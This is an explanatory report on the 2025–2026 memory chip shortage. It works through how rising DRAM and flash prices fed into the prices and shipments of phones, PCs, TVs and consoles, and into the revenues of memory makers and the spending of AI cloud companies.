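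PC makers could also put less memory in each laptop, as HP planned to do, but there were limits. Windows 11 officially needs at least 4 gigabytes and runs poorly with that little. Microsoft requires at least 16 gigabytes for its Copilot Plus PCs, laptops designed to run some AI programs without an internet connection, so laptops with less could not carry that label. The companies were advertising AI features, but losing the label might not reduce sales much. Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, said consumers were "not buying based on AI".

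Phison, which makes SSD controllers, offered a product for this problem called aiDAPTIV, which uses a special SSD to hold some of the data that an AI program would normally keep in DRAM. Pua, its chief executive, said laptop makers could use it to cut memory from 32 to 16 gigabytes without making the PC less capable. At least five PC brands had reportedly signed up, according to DIGITIMES's *Phison leverages DRAM shortage to push AI PC with Nvidia, AMD, Intel* (2026).

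Pua's claim is too broad. The SSD can help a laptop run an AI model that would otherwise not fit, but flash is too slow to replace the DRAM that ordinary programs need, and flash was also running short. Another company, Ventiva, proposed replacing laptop fans with a silent cooling system to leave more room for memory, but this would not help a manufacturer that could not buy the chips.

AMD's David McAfee suggested that people with desktop PCs replace only the processor. Many gamers still had processors from 2018 or 2019 in AMD's AM4 socket, which also fits much faster processors released later. They could upgrade to one of those and keep their motherboard and DDR4 memory, whereas AMD's newest processors would require them to buy DDR5. McAfee said AM4 still accounted for 30–40% of AMD's business, presumably meaning its desktop processors. The advice also suited AMD, which would sell a processor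 to someone who could not afford a new PC. It was still the most practical idea at the show, because it required no new memory.

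## How did dearer memory reach the prices of devices?

Higher memory prices took between a couple of months and most of a year to reach shoppers. Device makers first used up the memory they had in stock or had ordered at older prices. After that, they could accept a lower profit, charge more, put less memory in the device or stop selling it, and many combined these. Raspberry Pi raised its prices in December 2025 and Samsung charged more for its new Galaxy phones in February 2026, while Apple kept the iPhone's price unchanged until September.

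### Why shop prices changed late

Suppose a laptop maker puts $50 of memory in each laptop, and the contract price doubles on January 1. If the maker has two months of memory in stock, only the laptops it builds from March contain memory that cost $100. Its average memory cost for the quarter is $67 per laptop, a third more than before. The March laptops then spend several weeks in transit, and shops sell their older ones first. A shopper might not see a price based on the $100 memory until May.

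A maker can also raise prices before its own costs go up. It will have to replace each laptop it sells from old stock with one that costs $50 more to build, so delaying the price increase only uses up the cheaper stock faster.

HP had agreements covering all the memory it needed for its 2026 financial year, which ends in October, according to PC Gamer's *HP warns that memory now makes up around 35% of the cost*. The agreements evidently did not fix the price. Invezz's *How are PC, smartphone makers handling memory chip shortage?* reported that HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said on February 24 that memory costs had risen by roughly 100% from one quarter to the next.

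According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple faces unprecedented memory cost increases as RAM prices continue to surge*, Apple was still benefiting in November 2026 from memory it had bought at lower prices. It had also offset some of the increase in memory costs by cutting other costs and raising some prices.

### The arithmetic

If memory makes up a share *s* of a device's parts cost (its bill of materials) and the price of memory rises by a fraction *g*, while everything else stays the same:

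- parts cost rises by *s* × *g*
- memory's new share is *s*(1 + *g*) / (1 + *sg*)

If memory accounts for 15% of a laptop's parts cost and its price doubles (*s* = 0.15 and *g* = 1), the parts cost rises by 15%. Memory's share rises to 0.30 ÷ 1.15, or 26%, rather than 30%, because the total has grown too.

If a device's parts cost $400, including $60 for memory, and the memory rises to $120, the total rises to $460. If the maker was charging shops $600, it had $200 left for assembly, development, marketing and profit. It can keep that $200 by charging $660, which is 10% more. To keep the same percentage margin, it has to charge $690, or 15% more. Shops add their own percentage on top, so the shop price can rise by more than the increase in the cost of the memory. Counterpoint Research's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might Be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* estimates the same effect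 for a phone with a wholesale price of about $800. Its parts would cost over $150 more by mid-2026 than in early 2025, which could add more than $200 to the shop price.

Putting less memory in a device usually offsets only part of a large price increase. Halving the memory cancels out a doubling of its price, but few devices can lose half their memory and still work well. Going from 16 gigabytes to 12 makes up for a price increase of only a third.

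### What the reported shares imply

The formula also works backwards, to find how much the price of memory changed. If a company gives memory's share *s* before and after the change, we can calculate *s* / (1 − *s*) for each share and divide the new value by the old one. The result is the new price of memory as a multiple of the old price, assuming that the amount of memory and the cost of the other parts have not changed.

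| Device | Share before | Share after | Implied memory price | Increase in parts cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVs, January 2026 estimate | 2.5–3% | 6–7% | about 2.5 times | about 4% |
| 65-inch TV, first quarter of 2026 | 2–3% | 10% | 3.6–5.4 times | 8–9% |
| 32-inch TV, first quarter of 2026 | 6–7% | 15% | 2.3–2.8 times | 9–11% |
| HP's PCs, estimate for financial year 2026 | 15–18% | 35% | 2.5–3.1 times | 26–31% |
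| Phone with $800 wholesale price | about 13% | up to 40% | up to 4.3 times | up to 44% |

The January TV shares come from TrendForce's *Surging Memory, Panel, and Precious Metal Prices Weigh on TV Brand Profitability* (2026). They imply that the price TV brands paid for DRAM rose much less than the contract price of the 4-gigabyte DDR4 used in many 4K TVs, which had more than quadrupled in a year. If brands had paid four times the old price, DRAM would have made up about 10% of the parts cost instead of 6–7%. The brands had bought memory early to avoid later increases, so much of the difference had probably not reached their costs yet. In May, TrendForce's *Global TV Shipments Hit a Post-Pandemic High for the Same Period* (2026) put the share for a 65-inch set at 10%.

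HP's estimate of 35% of parts cost covers both memory and storage, though some headlines mentioned only memory. The estimate is for a whole year, so it includes cheaper months at the beginning. TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 18–23% in the last quarter of 2025 and 90–95% in the next, which would bring them to about 2.3 times their starting level in half a year. HP's figure of 2.5 to 3.1 times is a little higher, which suggests HP expected further increases after March. If prices had only doubled, memory and storage would have made up about 28% of HP's parts cost.

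Dearer memory could account for the estimated rise in the iPhone's parts cost. Memory made up just over 10% of the parts cost of an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to Counterpoint figures in GamesBeat. TrendForce estimated that memory for a 256-gigabyte Pro model would cost nearly 400% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Qureshi (2026), in *Memory Costs Forcing Apple to Raise iPhone 18 Prices*. A 400% increase in a part that makes up 10% of the cost adds 40% to the total. TrendForce estimated the total increase for the iPhone 18 Pro at about 38%, according to Lilly (2026), in *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro Part Costs Explode 38% On Soaring Memory Prices*. Lilly also names the phone's more advanced processor as a cause, but by this arithmetic it would have added little, unless Apple saved a similar amount on other parts.

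### Why cheap phones suffered most

In December 2025, IDC (2025) put memory at 15–20% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone and 10–15% for an expensive one. The share was higher in the cheapest phones. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* estimated that the parts cost of a phone with 6 gigabytes of DRAM, 128 gigabytes of flash and a wholesale price below $200 would rise 25% in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory would then make up 43% of that cost.

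Those two numbers imply how much the price of memory rose. If the parts cost $100 before, they cost $125 afterwards, and memory accounted for $53.75 of that. All of the extra $25 was memory, so memory cost $28.75 before, or about 29% of the parts cost. Its price rose by 87% in one quarter, close to the 90% or so that TrendForce forecast for phone memory.

The table applies the same 87% to a cheap phone and an expensive one. The parts costs and profits are invented, but the differences between the two phones are typical.

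| | $200 phone | $1,000 phone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all parts | $140 | $450 |
| Cost of memory | $41 | $59 |
| Extra cost when memory rises 87% | $35 | $51 |
| Extra cost as a share of the phone's price | 18% | 5% |
| Profit before | $10 | $250 |
| Profit after, at the same price | −$25 | $199 |

The cost of the expensive phone rises more in dollars, but its maker can cover the increase out of profit. The maker of the cheap phone loses money on every sale unless it raises the price by at least an eighth, and people who buy $200 phones are the least able to pay more. Reducing the memory is also harder in a cheap phone, because a phone with 4 gigabytes of DRAM already runs some apps poorly, while one with 16 would still work well with 12.

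Sellers of cheap phones often had worse memory contracts too. According to TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026), companies such as Transsion and Realme struggled partly because they depended on DRAM at open-market prices. Larger Chinese brands had better access to supplies and more expensive phones to sell.

By the second quarter, the increases were large at every price. These are Counterpoint's estimates. The premium DRAM figure is as reported by 9to5Google, and the last column is from Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BOM Component-Cost Dynamics Amid Memory Price Spikes*.

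| Type of phone | Memory's share of parts cost, first quarter of 2026 | Parts cost in second quarter, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end | 43% | +70% |
| Mid-range | 25% | +52% |
| Premium | 23% for DRAM alone | nearly +50% |

Almost all of the 70% increase in the parts cost of low-end phones came from memory, so memory must have made up at least 41% of the new cost (70 ÷ 170), and probably about half. In mid-range phones it made up 40%, more than the 36% Counterpoint had expected. Memory could explain the whole 52% increase there only if it had been less than 9% of the cost a year earlier, well below IDC's range, so some other parts had probably become more expensive too. In premium phones, DRAM had overtaken the main processor as the most expensive part.

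Phone makers responded by ordering fewer entry-level models. Counterpoint also saw fewer mid-range phones with the better processors and cameras, so some buyers got a worse camera because memory had become more expensive. Counterpoint had expected cheap phones to cost about $30 more in shops, according to TahawulTech. Nabila Popal of IDC thought phones under $100 would become "permanently uneconomical", Invezz reported. If so, the people who buy them will have to spend more, buy a used phone or keep their old one.

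### How phone prices changed

In January 2026 Samsung warned that it might have to reprice its products. Analysts told Reuters that makers of low- and mid-range devices, such as Xiaomi, would probably be affected most by the shortage. Xiaomi had already charged slightly more for its Redmi K90 in October 2025, and its president, Lu Weibing, blamed the cost of memory.

| Phone | Earlier price | New price | When |
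|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi Redmi K90, 256 GB | 2,499 yuan (K80) | 2,599 yuan | October 2025 |
| Samsung Galaxy S26, 256 GB | $859 (S25) | $899 | February 2026 |
| Samsung Galaxy S26 Plus | $999 (S25 Plus) | $1,099 | February 2026 |
| Google Pixel 11 Pro | Pixel 10 Pro, with 16 GB of DRAM | about $100 more, with 12 GB | summer 2026 |
| Apple iPhone 17 | $799 | $899 | September 2026 |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | $1,099 (17 Pro) | about $100 more | September 2026 |

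The cheapest Galaxy S26 cost $100 more than the cheapest S25, an increase of 12.5%, but had twice the storage. Samsung had sold the S25 with 128 gigabytes for $799 and did not offer that size in the S26. Invezz gives the increase as 4.7%, which is correct when both phones have 256 gigabytes.

Google raised the price of the Pixel 11 Pro and cut its memory from 16 gigabytes to 12. Gibson (2026) reports in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* that, according to the research firm GlobalData, Apple, Google and Samsung had all raised premium phone prices by roughly $100. If DRAM cost four times as much as a year earlier, Google would have paid four times as much for 16 gigabytes as it had before, and 12 gigabytes would have cost three times that earlier amount. The cut would have saved a quarter of the new cost but left most of the increase.

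GlobalData said phone makers had largely waited until the summer to raise prices, after PC makers had already done so. Samsung was an exception, with increases in February. Most phone makers set a price at launch and keep it until the next model, so the increases arrived with new phones. Carriers could then hide some of the increase in longer installment plans, which lower the monthly payment but not the total.

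The rise in the average phone price overstates how much any one phone went up. In February, IDC forecast that the average would rise 14% to a record $523, according to Popal and Jeronimo (2026). Two months earlier, it had expected an increase of 3–8%, according to Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*. Part of the 14% comes from cheap phones disappearing. If shops sell five phones at $200 and five at $700, the average is $450. If they stop selling two of the cheap ones and no price changes, the average rises 14% to $512.

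### Why Apple could wait

Apple had advantages over the makers of cheap phones. Memory was a smaller part of its costs, it made much more profit on each phone, and it bought on long contracts. It also usually kept iPhone prices in the United States steady between its September launches. Reuters noted in January that Apple had absorbed hundreds of millions of dollars in tariff costs in 2025 without charging customers more.

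None of this protected Apple indefinitely. In June, Tim Cook said the company could not entirely avoid the rise in chip prices and was still deciding which products would cost more and when, according to TechNews' *記憶體價格漲不停，外媒估 iPhone 18 Pro 起價上看 1,299 美元* (2026). Apple raised Mac and iPad prices that month.

iPhone prices followed in September. Apple usually cuts the price of older iPhones when new ones come out, but this time it added $100 to all four that it kept on sale in the United States (the iPhone 16, 17, 17e and Air), according to iClarified's *Apple Raises Prices on All Older iPhones Still on Sale by $100* (2026). Unlike the iPhone 18 Pro, these phones had no new processor or camera to explain the increase, so they are better evidence of rising costs.

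Apple seems to have passed on only part of the added cost of the new phones. In July, Counterpoint estimated that the parts for an iPhone 18 Pro Max could cost nearly $300 more than those for its predecessor, mostly because of memory (Hess, 2026, *Apple iPhone 18 Pro Max BOM could jump US$300*). A price increase of roughly $100 would cover about a third of that. The increase was also smaller than the 10–20% that TrendForce had projected for the iPhone 18 series. Apple's stock of cheaper memory may have covered some of the difference, in which case the phones will cost more to build once that stock runs out.

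Apple expected this. On November 2 it warned that memory would keep getting more expensive and reduce its margin over the holidays, but said it had taken steps to lock in supplies, according to CNA's *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Apple's "manufacturing bill" had climbed by $33 billion in a few months. The figure more likely describes orders that Apple has committed to pay for later, because actually spending that much more would have wiped out a large part of its profit.

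### PCs

PC makers gave the clearest warnings of higher prices. In 2025, TrendForce said Dell and Lenovo planned to raise prices by as much as 20% in early 2026, according to Reuters. HP said in November that it would charge more.

HP's figures show why 20% was plausible. Memory and storage added 26–31% to its parts cost. If parts make up three quarters of what HP charges for a PC, passing on the whole increase would raise the price by 20–23%. Channel Dive reported that HP planned to recover the full amount through price increases and savings. It was approving new suppliers and changing what it put in its PCs, and it had halved the time it took to test new parts. HP also named trade-related costs in the same results (Blanchard, 2026, *HP Q1 FY 2026 Earnings*), so not every increase in its prices was due to memory. The 26–31% excludes those costs because it is based only on memory and storage's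 share of the parts cost.

By late February, Dell had raised the prices of several business laptops and desktops with 32 gigabytes of memory by $130 to $230, or about $4 to $7 per gigabyte, Invezz reported. For a $1,500 laptop, that would be a 9–15% increase, a little below what TrendForce had predicted. These increases are better evidence of the shortage's effect on Dell's prices than the January launch prices of its XPS laptops.

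Lenovo warned its resellers of coming price increases in the last week of February, according to Channel Dive. I-Connect007's *Revises Down 2026 Global Notebook Shipments to a 5.4% YoY Decline* reported that TrendForce thought even Lenovo might have to raise list prices, but that its size could keep the increases smaller than its rivals'. Some companies put off increases on PCs for home users to avoid losing sales. It was easier to raise prices for businesses first, since they often buy the same model for years and would have to test a replacement.

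The device price increases of early 2026 were too small to cover the later rise in memory costs. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory needs sixteen 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, which would have cost $96 on the spot market in August 2025 and $965 in late November 2026. Contract prices probably rose by less, but adding $230 to the laptop's price would cover only about a quarter of the $869 difference in spot prices.

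Raspberry Pi's small computers offer the best way to separate the effect of memory costs on prices from other causes. The company sells the same board with different amounts of memory, so tariffs, exchange rates and the price of other parts affect every version in much the same way. Its chief executive called the rise in memory costs "painful" when he announced the first price increases in December, Reuters reported. The company raised prices again in February.

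| Raspberry Pi 5 | Before December 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | $50 | $55 | $65 | 30% |
| 4 GB | $60 | $70 | $85 | 42% |
| 8 GB | $80 | $95 | $125 | 56% |
| 16 GB | $120 | $145 | $205 | 71% |

Raspberry Pi raised prices more for boards with more memory. The 16-gigabyte version went up by $85 and the 2-gigabyte version by $15, so the extra 14 gigabytes accounted for $70, or $5 per gigabyte. That is within the range of Dell's per-gigabyte increases, although the two companies use different kinds of DRAM. In December, Raspberry Pi also introduced a 1-gigabyte version for $45, a cheaper option for projects that need little memory.

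### TVs

A TV needs little memory compared with a phone or PC, so the shortage affected its price less. In January, TrendForce still considered higher prices for new models unavoidable, because TV makers had been selling at very low prices and had little profit to give up. It expected smaller brands to have the most trouble.

TrendForce named three rising costs: memory, display panels and precious metals. Panels make up 40–50% of the cost of a TV, so a fairly small change in their price affects the total as much as a large change in the price of memory. If panels are 45% of the cost, a 9% increase in their price adds about 4% to the cost of the TV, the same as the effect of dearer memory that TrendForce described in January. By the end of the first quarter, memory had added more than twice as much, and panel prices would have had to rise by around 20% to match it.

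Brands mostly responded by changing which TVs they sold. They dropped small, low-profit sets and promoted 65- and 75-inch models, and TrendForce expected shipments of 32-inch TVs to fall 9.1% in 2026. Some brands that had specialized in small sets moved to larger ones with ordinary high-definition screens. These changes don't show up as a price increase on any particular model, but a shopper could find the usual cheap 32-inch TV gone, or buy a bigger one with a less detailed picture than a 4K set.

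### Consoles and the effect of tariffs

Console makers had fewer choices. Developers write games for a fixed amount of memory, so Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo could not reduce the memory in a console already on sale without breaking games. They also sell consoles at little profit or at a loss, and earn most of their money from games and subscriptions. If a console's parts cost $450 and memory makes up 15% of that, doubling the price of memory adds about $68, which can easily be more than the maker earned on the console.

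In January, Tobey Gonnerman of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide told Reuters to expect "significantly higher prices" for gaming devices very soon. But all three companies had already raised some American prices in 2025.

| Console | Earlier price | New price | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Xbox Series X | $500 | $600, then $650 | May and October 2025 |
| Nintendo Switch (the original) | $300 | $340 | August 2025 |
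| Sony PlayStation 5, with disc drive | $500 | $550 | August 2025 |

New American tariffs on imports are a more likely cause of these increases than the memory shortage. Most of the increases came before the steepest rise in DRAM prices, which began in the autumn, and the companies cited market conditions or the wider economy when they announced them. When Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 in Europe in April 2025, it cited inflation and exchange rates. That November, when memory prices were already climbing, it took $100 off the console for Black Friday, probably because it had enough stock or expected to earn the money back from games.

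Memory is a more likely explanation for the price increases that followed. An American analyst found that gaming hardware had become 16% more expensive in 2026 alone, according to GamesRadar+'s *Gaming hardware costs have gone up 16% just in 2026*. For a $550 console, that would be an extra $88. Like the average price of a phone, the figure may partly reflect people buying more expensive models. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, had planned to release its Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, in early 2026. It had not yet announced a price when memory costs jumped, so it postponed the launch, an option the console makers did not have.

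## Who lost and who gained during 2026?

Phone and PC makers shipped far fewer devices in 2026 than forecasters had expected in January, while memory makers earned more than ever. Shipments fell most sharply in the third quarter, when those of both phones and PCs were about 20% lower than a year earlier. In the same quarter, DRAM makers' revenue was almost five times what it had been a year earlier. AI companies got a growing share of the world's memory, but they also paid the higher prices.

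### Phones and PCs against the January forecasts

In January, IDC and Counterpoint both expected phone shipments to fall by at least 2% in 2026, which would be the first annual decline since 2023, Reuters reported. IDC expected PC shipments to fall by at least 4.9%, after growth of 8.1% in 2025. In IDC's worst case, Mims reported, phone shipments would fall by 5% and PC shipments by nearly 9%.

| | January forecast for 2026 | IDC's worst case for 2026 | Second quarter, compared with a year earlier | Third quarter, compared with a year earlier |
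|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | at least −2% | −5% | −6% | −20% to −22% |
| PCs | at least −4.9% | nearly −9% | −3.8% | −20% to −21% |

Three research firms found that phone shipments fell by 20% to 22% in the third quarter of 2026. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) counted 255.3 million phones and called the fall the largest for any quarter to date. Omdia counted 254.7 million, a fall of 20%, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Counterpoint also found a 20% fall, the worst third quarter since 2012, according to KSL's *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026). Omdia had found a much smaller fall of 6% in the second quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* (2026).

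By these counts, makers shipped 64 to 72 million fewer phones than in the third quarter of 2025, a drop equal to 5–6% of a normal year's 1.25 billion. Even if shipments in the other three quarters had matched 2025, the year's total would have been at or below IDC's worst case.

IDC's main forecast for PCs, a fall of 4.9% in 2026, also looks too optimistic. It implied a drop of 14 million PCs over the whole year, but IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) counted 62.7 million shipped in the third quarter, about 16 million fewer than a year earlier. By October IDC was forecasting a fall of 11.3% for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026). For the year to end that far down, the fourth quarter would have to be nearly as bad as the third.

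EconoTimes published a separate count of 57 million PCs for the third quarter, down 21%. The two totals differ by almost 6 million, probably because the firms define a PC differently, but they show nearly the same fall.

Shipments are devices that makers send to shops, carriers and distributors, and people may buy them months later. This delay matters most for PCs, because makers and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price increases, and shops were still selling those machines in the third quarter. PC shipments normally rise from the second quarter to the third, but in 2026 they fell by 9.1%. Some of the 20% fall was therefore due to the early stocking, and people probably bought more PCs that summer than makers shipped. Besides memory, IDC blamed disrupted deliveries and a weakening economy.

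For phones, the bias may be in the opposite direction. IDC found that some brands had raised their production plans despite slow sales, because they expected parts to be even harder to get in 2027. Omdia noted that shops and distributors were reluctant to restock, since each phone now tied up more of their cash.

The falls of about 20% exclude game consoles. In January, TrendForce forecast that console sales would drop 4.4% in 2026, after growing an estimated 5.8% in 2025. Console makers sell a large part of each year's machines over the winter holidays, so results up to September would be a poor test of that forecast.

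### Which device makers lost most

Analysts told Reuters in January that makers of cheap and mid-range devices would suffer most, and they were right about phones. These are Omdia's figures for the third quarter.

| Phone maker | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Apple | about the same |
| Samsung | −5% |
| Xiaomi | −29% |
| Oppo | −39% |

In January, Chinese media reported that Oppo was cutting its target for the year by as much as 20%, but its fall in the third quarter was about twice as large.

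Apple and Samsung accounted for 45% of the phones shipped, or about 115 million. All the other brands shipped 140 million, down 30% from about 200 million a year earlier, while the two leaders' shipments fell by less than 3%. Samsung, unlike Apple, sells many cheap phones, and Omdia credited its entry-level and mid-range Galaxy A series with keeping it competitive. Secure supplies and profits from expensive models probably helped Samsung keep those cheaper phones in the shops.

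Buyers of cheap phones lost as well. Omdia found that higher prices were reducing demand, particularly in emerging markets, and IDC found that many people were keeping their old phones longer.

Size did not help as much in the PC market. Lenovo, the largest PC maker, shipped 15 million PCs in the third quarter, 23% fewer than a year earlier and a slightly larger fall than the market's. In late 2025 it had built up a stockpile of memory about 50% larger than usual. This may have kept its costs down for a few months, but it would have run out well before the summer.

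Investors had expected such losses before the year began. Shares in Raspberry Pi, Xiaomi, Dell, HP and Lenovo all fell in the last three months of 2025, with Xiaomi's falling most, by 27.2%. Intel's shares dropped 13% in after-hours trading on January 22, when it forecast lower revenue and profit than analysts had expected. The memory shortage was only part of Intel's problem, because the company was also short of its own processors.

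### The memory makers' revenue

DRAM makers took in $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 81% more than in the previous quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). They took in $154.7 billion in the second quarter, as Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported, and $192.6 billion in the third, for a nine-month total of $444 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, they had taken in $41.4 billion, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

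| DRAM revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $13.5 billion | $72.8 billion | 5.4 |
| SK Hynix | $13.8 billion | $55.3 billion | 4.0 |
| Micron | $10.7 billion | $39.8 billion | 3.7 |
| All other makers | $3.5 billion | $24.7 billion | 7.1 |
| Total | $41.4 billion | $192.6 billion | 4.7 |

The smaller companies grew fastest, although they make almost no HBM. China's CXMT accounts for most of this group. Taiwan's Winbond increased its revenue by 49% in the third quarter alone, and PSMC's sales of its own DRAM rose 74%, though only to $200 million.

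SK Hynix had benefited most from the AI boom in 2025, but it gained less than Samsung from the 2026 shortage, partly because it depended most on HBM, whose prices were fixed for the year. In the second quarter it had record earnings but lost market share, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026). Older HBM had become cheaper, and HBM4 launched late.

Flash makers had a similar year. Choi put third-quarter flash revenue at about five times its level a year earlier. Kioxia's revenue rose 40% in that quarter, with about 25% from higher prices and the rest from larger shipments. Sandisk's share of flash bits shipped rose by one percentage point, but its share of revenue fell by two because other makers sold more of the expensive data center drives.

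### How could revenue rise 369% when shipments rose 4%?

Counterpoint reported that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, up 369% from the same quarter of 2025, and that the number of bits shipped grew only about 4% from the previous quarter (钛媒体, *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%*, 2026). News reports often put the two percentages side by side, although they cover different periods.

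Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in bits gives the change in price, but only if both cover the same period.

| | Revenue | Bits shipped | Implied price per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, over a year | 5.0 times | 1.14 times | 4.4 times |
| DRAM, over a quarter | 1.245 times | 1.04 times | 1.20 times |
| DRAM, over a year | 4.69 times | about 1.2 times (assumed) | about 3.9 times |

The flash figures are the most reliable because Choi gives both revenue and bits for the same year. The quarterly DRAM figures combine revenue data from TrendForce with bit data from Counterpoint. The last row assumes that makers shipped 20% more DRAM than a year earlier, the growth Micron expected for the industry in 2026. Treating the 4% as annual growth would put the price at 4.5 times its level a year earlier instead of 3.9 times, and would wrongly suggest that the industry had hardly increased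 its output.

Higher prices account for nearly all of the extra revenue. Selling 20% more DRAM at the prices of a year earlier would have added about $8 billion, but revenue actually rose by about $150 billion.

### Profits, and Samsung's divided results

Making a chip costs about the same whether it sells for $10 or $40, so most of that increase became profit. TechRadar reported that Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter was 107.4 trillion won, or about $80 billion, up from about 20 trillion won in the last quarter of 2025, which was then a record. The $80 billion is more than three times the combined losses of Samsung's chip division, SK Hynix and Micron in the slump of 2022 and 2023.

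Samsung sold roughly $101 billion of DRAM and flash in the quarter. If its other businesses together broke even, it made a profit of about 80 cents on each dollar of those sales.

SK Hynix and Micron had record profits too, according to TechRadar. In June, TechInsights predicted that the three companies' DRAM businesses would generate about $300 billion of free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) in 2026.

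Samsung's phone and network division nevertheless made an operating loss in the third quarter. Its phone shipments had fallen by only 5%, and it had raised the prices of its main models in February, so a lack of customers cannot be the main cause. The cost of parts is a more likely cause, and Samsung's own memory division supplied many of the most expensive parts.

An invented example shows how one company can both gain and lose. Suppose its phone division sells a phone for $400 and spends $330 on everything except memory. Its memory division makes the memory for $15 and charges the phone division the market price.

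| Profit per phone | Memory at $40 | Memory at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone division | $30 | −$50 |
| Memory division | $25 | $105 |
| Samsung as a whole | $55 | $55 |

The phone division goes from a profit to a loss, but Samsung as a whole earns the same $55, because the extra $80 only moves from one division to the other. In that sense, the loss makes the phone business look worse for Samsung than it is. But Samsung could earn $105 by selling the memory to a cloud company without making a phone. It still has good reasons to keep making phones. If it stopped, it would still have to pay for many of the phone division's engineers and factories, and customers who switched to another brand might not come back when memory became cheap again.

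Xiaomi and Oppo have no memory division. When they pay $80 more for the memory in a phone, the money leaves the company.

### Carmakers, small firms and companies with their own servers

Cars and telecom equipment often use older types of memory, which the big three were phasing out. Mims warned in January that carmakers might run short of chips and have to delay production, as they did during the pandemic. Carmakers can afford to pay more for memory than phone makers can. If the memory in a $40,000 car goes from $50 to $200, that adds $150, or about 0.4%, to the cost of the car. A missing chip is a much bigger problem because the factory cannot finish the car without it, and engineers may need many months to test a replacement.

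The rising sales of Nanya and Winbond suggest that buyers of older memory were paying much more by the autumn. It is not clear from these sales whether any car factory had to stop production. Some carmakers, such as General Motors, had long-term agreements to protect them.

Small device makers had neither the budgets of carmakers nor the contracts of the largest phone companies, and in January some could not finish their products because they lacked memory. Mims reported that some firms were considering chips from China's CXMT, although American lawmakers disliked the idea, and that others were looking for used chips. Valve could postpone its Steam Machine because it earns most of its money from its game store, but a delay of several months can use up all the cash of a start-up with one product.

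Demand for used chips helped a few small companies. Caramon, which takes memory out of retired servers and resells it for PCs, increased its monthly sales from about $500,000 to nearly $900,000 within a few months. If its prices rose by 50%, as market prices did in the last quarter of 2025, it was selling only about 20% more memory.

Companies that run their own servers need the same DDR5 modules as the cloud companies but buy far fewer. Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit. Its research director, MS Hwang, said 20 to 30 cents was once usual. At $1.90, the memory for a server with 512 gigabytes costs about $7,800, and at 25 cents it would cost about $1,000. A firm replacing 20 servers would pay about $135,000 more. A small customer would probably pay more than the average price, since the average includes the prices that the largest buyers negotiated.

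### What AI companies paid

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast that their total capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, partly because of memory prices. The table shows these percentages as amounts, with total spending in 2025 set at 100.

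| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 198 | 297 |
| DRAM and flash | – | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | – | 105 | 95 |

By these estimates, the companies would spend about 50% more in 2027 but have about 9% less left for buildings, power, networks and processors.

TrendForce's summary gives the shares but omits the method used to calculate them, which makes a large difference. For example, cloud companies buy much of their HBM inside GPUs and pay Nvidia a single price for both, so an analyst has to decide how much of that price to count as memory.

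Microsoft's accounts suggest that the 2027 estimate of 68% is too high. In one quarter of 2026, about 75% of its capital spending went on short-lived equipment such as GPUs and CPUs. If memory were 68% of all its capital spending, it would take up 91% of the equipment budget and leave almost nothing for processors. The 2026 estimate of 47% would take up 63%, which is easier to believe, though the estimate is still rough. Microsoft is only one company, and its mix of spending varies from quarter to quarter. But TrendForce also thought that cloud companies might respond to high prices by ordering systems with less memory, which would lower the share.

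Avril Wu, an analyst at TrendForce, told Mims that AI companies might also cope by opening some ambitious data centers with less memory than planned and adding more later.

In the autumn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the amount of scarce DRAM in people's PCs "quite terrible" on the podcast Cheeky Pint, TechRadar reported. After a backlash, he said his remarks had been taken out of context and wrote on X, "I want you to have so much RAM." PCs use less DRAM than his first remark suggests. At 16 gigabytes each, the 285 million PCs in a normal year need 4.6 exabytes, about 11% of world output if world output is around 40 exabytes.

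The phones and PCs missing from the third quarter's shipments would have needed about 0.8 exabytes of DRAM, assuming 8 gigabytes per phone and 16 per PC. Some of that memory was already going elsewhere. The full amount would fill the memory of 20 data centers with 40,000 Rubin GPUs each.

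## How accurate were the January 2026 price forecasts?

Forecasters correctly expected memory prices to rise in the first quarter of 2026, but greatly underestimated how much. On January 5 TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 55–60% from the previous quarter. They rose 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). Counterpoint's January forecast was also far too low. TrendForce's revised forecast came very close, but it was published on February 2, when a third of the quarter was over.

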